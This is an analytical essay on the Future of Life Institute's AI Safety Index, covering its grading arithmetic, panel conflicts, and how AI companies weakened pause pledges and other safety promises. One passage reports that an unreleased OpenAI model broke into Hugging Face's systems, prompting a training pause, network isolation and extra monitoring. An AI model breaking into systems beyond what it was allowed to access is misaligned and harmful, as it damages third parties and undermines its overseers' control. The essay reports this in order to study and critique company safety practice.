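The AI Safety Index reports scores to two decimal places, but they are based on a panel's opinions. Its grades are good evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document more care than their rivals. A large fall in a company's score is probably meaningful, but a small one isn't. The overall level of the grades depends on how much care the experts think is enough, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) picks the experts.

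### From evidence to letter

FLI's researchers sort their evidence about each company into grading sheets, one for each of the six domains. On 3 June 2026 they sent the sheets for the latest edition to seven volunteer experts. Each expert graded the companies from A+ to F, against fixed standards, in the domains that matched their expertise. FLI did not tell them how much weight to give each indicator. In Information Sharing, for example, one expert could give most weight to incident reports and another to the instructions that companies publish for their models.

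The Future of Life Institute then averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. On the grade-point scale a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0, and each value is the lowest average that earns that letter. If five experts gave a company a B, a B-, two C+s and a C in one domain, the average would be 2.46, which is a C+. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 in July 2026 was also a C+, 0.04 short of a B-.

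In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute printed the domain scores as decimals, so anyone can check that edition's arithmetic. Anthropic's six scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, its printed overall score. Averaging also reproduces the overall scores of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it is off by almost 0.02 for Meta and Zhipu AI. A difference that small matters only when a company's score is very close to a grade boundary.

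### How OpenAI lost its plus

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, so a drop of about 0.03 points lowered its grade to a C. Over the same months xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, or from a D to an F. The table shows the domain grades behind both changes.

| Domain | OpenAI, Dec 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | xAI, Dec 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
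| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | D | D- |
| Current Harms | C- | C | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C+ | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | C+ | C | D | F |
| Information Sharing | B | B- | C | D |
| Overall | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

Suppose five experts graded OpenAI in each of the six domains, giving thirty grades in all. If one of them lowers one grade from a B to a B-, the domain score drops by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Three such changes, or one expert marking the company a full letter lower in a single domain, would account for OpenAI's whole fall. A fall this small doesn't show whether OpenAI became more or less careful.

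Two of the eight experts left the panel between the two editions and one joined, but that probably doesn't explain xAI's fall. If everyone graded every domain and the six who stayed did not change their minds, the two who left would have had to give xAI about a C+ on average while the six gave it about a D-, which is hard to believe. xAI's grade also fell in all four domains where it was not already an F. The experts' reasons included "gaping holes" in its risk assessments and the lack of anyone with defined authority to act on the company's own thresholds. Part of the fall in Information Sharing may come from xAI's failure to answer FLI's survey this time, but that can't account for the other three domains.

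FLI uses arrows to mark changes in a company's letter grade from one edition to the next. OpenAI got a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud 0.11 without getting one, because their letter grades didn't change. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. FLI reports in its summary that xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, but in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, which was last. The steep fall in xAI's score is better evidence of decline than its drop in rank.

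Some of OpenAI's domain grades also changed more than its total, which stayed nearly the same. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+ in the same edition in which FLI named it the new leader in that domain. Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount. The two companies' testing may have gotten worse, or the experts may have expected more of it as the models became more dangerous. FLI's discussion of the domain does not make clear which.

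### Comparing one edition with another

The grading panels have changed considerably over the series. Only four people have sat on all four: Stuart Russell of Berkeley; David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, both AI researchers in Montreal; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Yoshua Bengio sat on only the first. FLI described the July 2026 panel as largely unchanged, which is fair, since six of its seven members had graded in December.

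The number of indicators also changed, falling from 42 in 2024 to 33 in July 2025 before rising again. FLI wrote that it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time. This is true of the last two editions, which differ by two indicators added to Current Harms, but much less true of the first.

Moving an indicator to another domain can matter as much as adding one, because all six domains count equally however many indicators they contain. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed lobbying on safety laws as one of five indicators under Governance & Accountability. By December it had moved lobbying to Information Sharing, where it was one of ten. If an expert weighs all the indicators in a domain equally, the move halves the effect of a company's lobbying on its overall score. The move may also help explain why Anthropic's governance grade dropped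 from an A- to a B- that autumn, since reviewers have generally approved of its engagement with lawmakers.

Adding a company to a scorecard should not change the other companies' grades, because experts grade each company against fixed standards. They may still judge a middling company more kindly when a worse one is on the same scorecard.

Each edition also stops collecting evidence weeks before it comes out. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that its December report covered nothing after 8 November and so missed new flagship models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

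Outsiders could judge most of these effects if they could see the individual grades, but FLI keeps those confidential "to ensure candid assessment". That is reasonable, since an academic might hesitate to fail a company that funds colleagues or hires students. But confidentiality also hides how much the experts disagree. Two Cs average 2.0, and so do a B and a D, so the average doesn't show whether the experts agreed. FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

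Some slips in the July 2026 report add to the uncertainty. A passage in the results gives OpenAI's grade as "C+, 2.28", although every table has a C. The report also says that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, which is misleading because the best grade was a D+. That sentence may have survived from an earlier draft, and Krishan (2026) repeated it in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* two days after the report's release. Neither slip changes a score, but readers rely on the summary far more than on the tables.

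### FLI as referee and campaigner

FLI grades the companies racing to build superintelligence, and it also wants governments to stop that race. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that, weeks before the December 2025 index, FLI recruited public figures from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, to sign its statement against superintelligence. Max Tegmark draws political conclusions from the grades. According to The American Bazaar, he told NBC News that the report had so many Cs, Ds and Fs only because there were "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches". High grades would undercut that argument, so FLI has some interest in low ones.

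The grades come from a panel rather than FLI's staff. FLI selects the panel's members for their expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. By conflicts it seems to mean ties to the companies, since several panellists have had ties to FLI or its cause. Tegmark invited the first panel. Russell and Bengio, who both sat on it, had advised FLI on the pause letter. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Revanur's group campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators concerns how companies respond to proposed safety laws. Axios wrote that the panel's members share significant concerns about advanced AI. FLI concedes in its list of limitations that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

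A panel like this one will probably grade low, above all on existential safety, but it is less clear that it will favour some companies over others. A sceptic about existential risks might want to leave that domain out of the 2024 scores and average the other five. Anthropic then rises from 2.13 to 2.24, Google DeepMind from 1.55 to 1.64, and OpenAI from 1.32 to 1.40. All six companies stay in the same order, so the ranking does not depend on sharing FLI's fears about superintelligence. Only two letter grades change. Zhipu goes from a D to a D+, and Meta goes from an F to a D-, so Meta's failing grade that year did depend on those fears.

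The scores also do not suggest that FLI favours its supporters. Elon Musk was an early backer of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but his company xAI has now received a failing grade.

The parts of the index that reward companies for dealing with FLI are harder to defend. In 2024 FLI cut one grade step, or 0.3 to 0.4 points, from the Transparency & Communication score of any company that did not engage with its survey. This lowered the overall score by about 0.05 to 0.07, roughly twice the drop that later removed the plus from OpenAI's grade. FLI said openly that it wanted to encourage participation, and it told the experts about the penalty so that they would not penalise companies twice. But a penalty meant to change behaviour makes the score a worse measurement, because a company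 with excellent safeguards might not want to answer 85 questions from a campaign group.

FLI has since dropped the penalty, but the Information Sharing domain now includes indicators for answering the survey and for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement. Nobody outside the panel knows how much weight the experts give them. If all ten indicators in the domain counted equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and getting an A rather than an F on both would add about 0.13 points. That would not change the order of the top companies, since Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. It could change the order lower down, where Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) scored 0.88 after answering the survey and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, scored 0.87.

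FLI also had discretion over the final grades in 2024. Its grading sheets told the experts that it would later add a bonus of a third of a grade step to the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu, because the leaders should meet a higher standard. FLI then dropped the bonus "for the sake of simplicity" and said that this did not change the ranking. That is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, or about 0.1 points. But elsewhere in the same report FLI called it a third of a *point*, which would have lifted Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44 and past OpenAI. Whichever figure is right, experts who thought small companies deserved some leniency may have withheld it because they expected FLI to add it later.

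### What the companies say

The companies have mostly responded with statements about themselves. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and evaluations and rigorously tests its models. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automatic message.

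Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected to the method. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that customers can run and adapt the models and build in the safety controls that suit them. Mistral added that a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it.

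The objection that the grades penalise companies for releasing open weights has some merit. One indicator rewards companies for preventing users from training the safeguards out of a model, which a company can hardly do once it has released the weights. In 2024 reviewers marked Meta down for publishing its weights for much the same reason, though some also thought that openness might reduce the concentration of power. But Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, mostly for failings unrelated to open weights. It had published no safety framework, and the experts found that its leaders played down the risks of frontier AI. It could have tested a model for dangerous abilities before release and still published the weights. Krishan pointed out that xAI, which is closed, and DeepSeek, which is open, ranked next to each other near the bottom of the table.

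FLI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. The index relies mainly on public information, and FLI must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. FLI often can't tell a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about them. It does not assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A company that publishes a lot therefore gains in the domain that rewards disclosure and also in the others, where there is more evidence to credit.

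This matters most for the Chinese companies. In its July 2025 edition, FLI cautioned that the index scores firms on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI. The grading sheets now explain Chinese rules to the experts, including binding ones on security assessments before a service launches. Each expert decides whether a company is more likely to follow its own voluntary commitments, as in the United States, or draft government standards, as in China. A company that obeys the law but promises nothing more will score poorly on an index that gives so much credit to published policies. The experts called one such strategy "complete passivity" on existential safety. That may be a fair judgment of a plan for superintelligence, but an F for governance is weak evidence that Z.ai is less careful day to day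 than a company with a D.

Tegmark defends the index partly by pointing to companies' participation. He told Axios that there was little interest at first but that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, and said, "It shows that they care." Answering does show that they care about the grade, but they may do so because they respect the exercise or because they lose points if they don't answer, and neither reason is evidence that the grades are right.

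### Do other raters agree?

If the grades mainly reflected FLI's own outlook, raters using a different method should reach a different ranking. The best test predates the index. In October 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for frontier AI safety, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, compared the policies with the practices. Fifteen researchers gave each policy two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might meet and none for those it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. The maximum was 84 points, and a score from 80% up to 90% earned a B.

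Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The four companies that FLI also graded in December 2024 finished in the same order in its index. The match in the order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI is close to luck, since one point out of 84 separated their scores of 75% and 74%, and OpenAI has outscored Google DeepMind in every FLI index since. Anthropic's lead and Meta's distance from the other three were much larger.

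The two exercises differ in how high their grades are. Anthropic earned a B from the Cambridge scorers and a C from FLI's experts fourteen months later, although it had hardly become less careful. The Cambridge scorers asked whether a company's policy matched a list of recommended practices. FLI's experts asked, among other things, whether its strategy would keep superintelligent AI under control, a far harder test. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the wording might be too broad.

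The Cambridge group also published its scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers can enter their own and see how the totals change. For example, someone who thinks a practice is pointless can give every company full marks for it. FLI's readers can't do anything similar with the experts' grades.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. Its ratings and FLI's came out within days of each other in July 2025. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that Anthropic came first in both and that both found worrying gaps even at the best-prepared companies. But the two ratings are not fully independent, because FLI built its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's four headings (how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk) and SaferAI gave FLI the evidence behind its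 own ratings. FLI's panel does its own scoring, so agreement about a framework shows that different judges read much the same material in a similar way. That gives some reassurance about the judges, but none about the choice of headings.

AI Lab Watch overlaps with the others too. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman uses the website, last updated in September 2025, to assess what leading companies do to avert catastrophes. FLI uses the site's list of the companies' safety research in the Existential Safety domain, adding newer papers and companies that the site leaves out. Stein-Perlman also co-wrote the Cambridge review.

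The raters agree that Anthropic documents its precautions best and that no company's precautions are good enough. But they all work mainly from what companies publish, so they would share any mistake that comes from trusting it. If Anthropic were only better than its rivals at writing about safety, these rankings would all still put it first.

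## Which promises did companies weaken or drop?

Ratings based on published policies can become outdated when companies rewrite those policies. Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s AI Safety Index, rewrote its policy in February 2026, removing its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. By July, FLI reported in the index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pause pledges, the promises in their safety frameworks to stop training or release when a model becomes too dangerous for the safeguards in place. OpenAI has also abandoned two older promises, one about helping a rival and one about computing power.

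The evidence is much better for Anthropic, because anyone can compare the versions of its policy line by line. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the index contains little more than a reviewer's remark about each.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the level it was reaching. It would test a model every three months and each time the model's effective training computation grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger slightly below the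 capabilities that worried it. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic also wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would measure the risk from its models against a world without other companies' models. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

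| | September 2023 (version 1.0) | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
| If a rival is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay |

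The middle column shows that the exception for rivals came before the 2026 rewrite. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic reasoned that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own models would add little to the total risk, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

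Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy by then. In October 2024 it reported on its policy updates page that it had fallen short of the letter of the policy in four ways during the first year. In one case it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change in May, when the company released Claude 4 Opus. That month Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard, so that its defenses no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

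Some of these changes look sensible, and three days hardly matter. But each time the company relaxes a standard, its promise to pause until it meets that standard becomes easier to keep, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

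An appendix contains what remains of the pause pledge. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained, it will delay until it can do the same. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up but might not delay.

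That leaves out a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, which is what people usually mean when they worry about racing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation.

FLI described the change as a move from a unilateral pause to a "consideration" of one that depends on competitors. This slightly understates the commitment in the appendix, since Anthropic wrote that it "will delay" in the first two situations. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether its rivals are safe. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. The July 2026 version, also titled Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has the appendix on competitors.

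Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement of version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly in "an anti-regulatory political climate". Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a RAND report's finding that the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

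An executive gave TIME a blunter reason, Semafor reported, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had ruled out a similar excuse in 2023.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what one thinks it promised. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, and it published the new text. But the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now disregarded any laboratory's promises.

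The timing supports the critics, because a pledge to pause matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic changed its pledge before that point. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the first of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing it would probably not have forced a pause, because the required security had been in place since May 2025. The next threshold required protection against theft by states, which Anthropic did not think it could manage alone.

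Outsiders will probably know more about Anthropic's risks under the new policy than they did under the old one, but the company has given them less ground to insist that it stop. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to external reviewers who may publish their disagreements. It also publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

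### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The company said it would release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. It would stop developing a model if the remaining risk was critical, the highest rating.

According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old ratings already accounted for safeguards, so this was a smaller change than it sounds. In a bigger change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really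 changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions have some value, especially the promise of a public admission, which would give outsiders something specific to respond to. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the others. One reviewer for FLI's index objected that the clause makes requirements depend on what competitors do.

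A month after the index came out, OpenAI did pause some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

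OpenAI's pause is the best evidence in the record that a company with a weakened pledge may still stop. However, OpenAI presented the pause as its own judgment and did not say that its framework had required one. It also chose how long the pause would last and what would end it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both revised their rules at about the time their models neared the strictest ones. Some of that is reasonable, since people who write rules for systems that do not exist yet will make mistakes, but it also means that neither company has had to operate for long under the strictest rules it wrote.

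Google DeepMind's commitment to pause was hedged from the start. Under its first framework, of May 2024, the company would put a model's development or release on hold, or take other measures, if the model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version added that DeepMind's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. One FLI reviewer judged that the company had "effectively voided" its earlier commitments to pause. According to Semafor, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested, much as Anthropic's had, that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

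Meta's February 2025 framework called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold. A reviewer wrote that Meta had since backslid on its pause commitments, but the index summary does not specify which words changed. Meta's overall score still rose in the same edition of the index, partly because its new framework described the risks in more detail.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

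In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

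No other promise in this record would have required a company to give up so much. A company that pledges to pause expects to resume, but the Charter would have had OpenAI stop competing with another developer and help it instead.

OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles does not include the clause. This omission is weaker evidence of retreat than Anthropic's rewrite, because a company can leave a promise out of a new document without revoking the old one.

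The clause would have been hard to enforce anyway, because OpenAI never explained who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or how to estimate its chance of success. An executive could always answer that the rival was not careful enough or not close enough to success. FLI did not test OpenAI's conduct against the clause in its 2024 scorecard, and probably could not have done so while OpenAI regarded itself as the leader.

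### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

The third OpenAI promise was to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. OpenAI set up the team that month to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the Asilomar principles, and Jan Leike.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year period. Leike wrote publicly that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never came close to receiving its share. OpenAI responded to the departures by saying that it would integrate the work into its wider research, but this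 did not explain why the team had been short of computing power.

The four years in OpenAI's computing pledge run until mid-2027, so the company could still deliver most of the total late. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured in July 2023 or how it would count safety work done elsewhere in the company.

The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it applied to a fixed stock of computing power while AI companies' capacity was growing fast. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled every year (an invented rate), a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been under 7% of its capacity after one year and a little over 2% after two. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety research could have had only a small share by the time the models became dangerous. This was still the most measurable promise that any leading laboratory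 had made about "commensurate resources". If OpenAI had published a baseline figure and an annual account, outsiders could have checked whether it kept the promise.

### How well did companies keep their promises to governments?

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, assesses all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgments and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

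The average score was just over half. (The paper gives it as 54% in one place and 53.3% in another, and the scores it lists average 52.5%.) The spread was wide:

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
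| Apple | 13% |

Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had less time to act on the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Signing may therefore have changed little, although the study can't show what the companies would have done without signing.

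Companies did worst at protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, none got full marks, and the average was about 17% (the paper also gives 22.9%, but its counts fit the lower figure). They did best at watermarking and otherwise marking AI-generated content, with a score of 92%, but this overstates their performance because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, and no company met the one on helping citizens understand the technology.

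OpenAI, which ranked highest, failed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams. It dissolved its Superalignment team the same year, although the indicator covers a broader kind of team.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its word, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might have good reason to say little about it. The first seven companies had also limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then available, so one that built no such model could argue that it had no obligations. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and some of the wording, such as "advancing privacy", was so vague that almost any effort could count. They recommend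 that commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. That March, METR, an evaluation group, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own three-month target for a final version, which it published in August 2025. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, FLI found that two other signatories, Mistral and Zhipu AI, had no framework.

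At least 60% of the signatories had published something within weeks of the deadline, which is respectable for a promise without penalties. The public deadline probably helped, as did the ease of checking whether a company had published a document.

In the same Seoul text, companies made the much stricter promise that, in the extreme, they would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, with no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed, and Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. When companies later made their own pause pledges depend on what competitors did, they also moved away from what they had promised governments, and this seems to have drawn much less notice than the changes to their own policies.

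### Does stopping alone make anyone safer?

The companies' main defence is Anthropic's argument that the danger to the world depends on all the developers together. Anthropic says that if one pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's would add an independent 2% chance. If both companies go ahead, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%. If Anthropic pauses, it is 10%. Pausing reduces the total risk only slightly, which is the point of the 2025 footnote about adding little to the total.

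Continuing would be safer than pausing only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier made the rival more careful. The rival's risk would have to fall from 10% to below about 8.2%, because at 8.2% the combined risk is 1 − 0.918 × 0.98, or about 10%, the same as if Anthropic paused. If the rival's risk stays above that, Anthropic adds to the danger by continuing, even if it sincerely wants the others to stop.

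So the defence depends on how much a careful company influences its rivals. Anthropic has some evidence of this influence. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons. But it gained that influence while its pause pledge was unconditional. One of FLI's reviewers thought that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", in which case its influence can also weaken other companies' frameworks.

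The reply to this defence is that conditional promises give each company a reason to wait for the others. If every company holds back only once it has proof that the rest have stopped, no one stops. A single careless developer is then enough to release all the others from their promises, and FLI's July 2026 index included three companies with failing grades. Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused, but conditional promises let those developers set the standard too, even if nobody pauses.

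Conditional promises can work. People often agree to contribute to a shared project only if enough others do, and this can be more effective than asking for volunteers. It works when everyone can see what the others have done and when the promises take effect together. The companies' frameworks provide for neither. Some of the companies called for a joint slowdown in 2026, but their calls had the same gap, since no company offered to go first.

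FLI's index now recommends that Anthropic restore its pledge to stop alone. Yet Max Tegmark's explanation for the failure of the 2023 pause was that no company could stop alone, which is nearly Anthropic's argument. The two positions are compatible if a pledge is useful even when it doesn't stop the race. It can oblige a company to prepare for a pause, and it gives employees and outsiders something definite to cite when managers want to continue. Anthropic made a similar case when it credited the old policy with forcing it to build stronger safeguards. It could have kept the pledge for dangers that come mainly from its own models, such as the theft of its weights, and made an exception for those that depend on the whole industry. It did keep an unconditional promise, but only to maintain at least its existing level 3 protections.

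The companies' defence looks incomplete under Principle 5 of the Asilomar text, on race avoidance. If a laboratory can't safely stop alone, under this principle it should be working with its rivals on the conditions under which they could all stop, including a way to check on one another. Anthropic's appendix comes closest to this by promising to match competitors who can show that their models are safe. But Anthropic admits there that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether that condition holds.

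## Is there a case where outside pressure changed a company's conduct?

Companies weakened many of their promises, but in the same years they also did several things critics had asked for. OpenAI posted its whistleblowing policy, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026. In the clearest case of outside influence, though a minor one, four large companies that would not fill in a Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey in 2024 were all filling it in by 2026. Anthropic's delay matters far more, but there is weaker evidence that outsiders caused it.

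### A test of influence

A change that follows criticism may have other causes. A case of influence is convincing if it meets four conditions:

- The company changed its conduct after the pressure began.
- The change matched what the critics had asked for, at least in part.
- The company or its staff acknowledged the pressure.
- No law, incident or move by a competitor explains the change better.

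Timing alone is weak evidence that criticism changed a company's conduct, because someone is always criticising the large AI companies. An acknowledgement from the company would be good evidence, but these are rare because executives seldom gain by admitting that critics influenced them. The judgement therefore depends mostly on how closely the change matches what critics requested and whether something else could explain it.

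### Answering FLI's survey

In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) filled in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the July 2026 edition.

The companies did exactly what FLI had asked. No law requires a company to fill in a nonprofit's questionnaire, and it is hard to think of an incident that would prompt one to do so.

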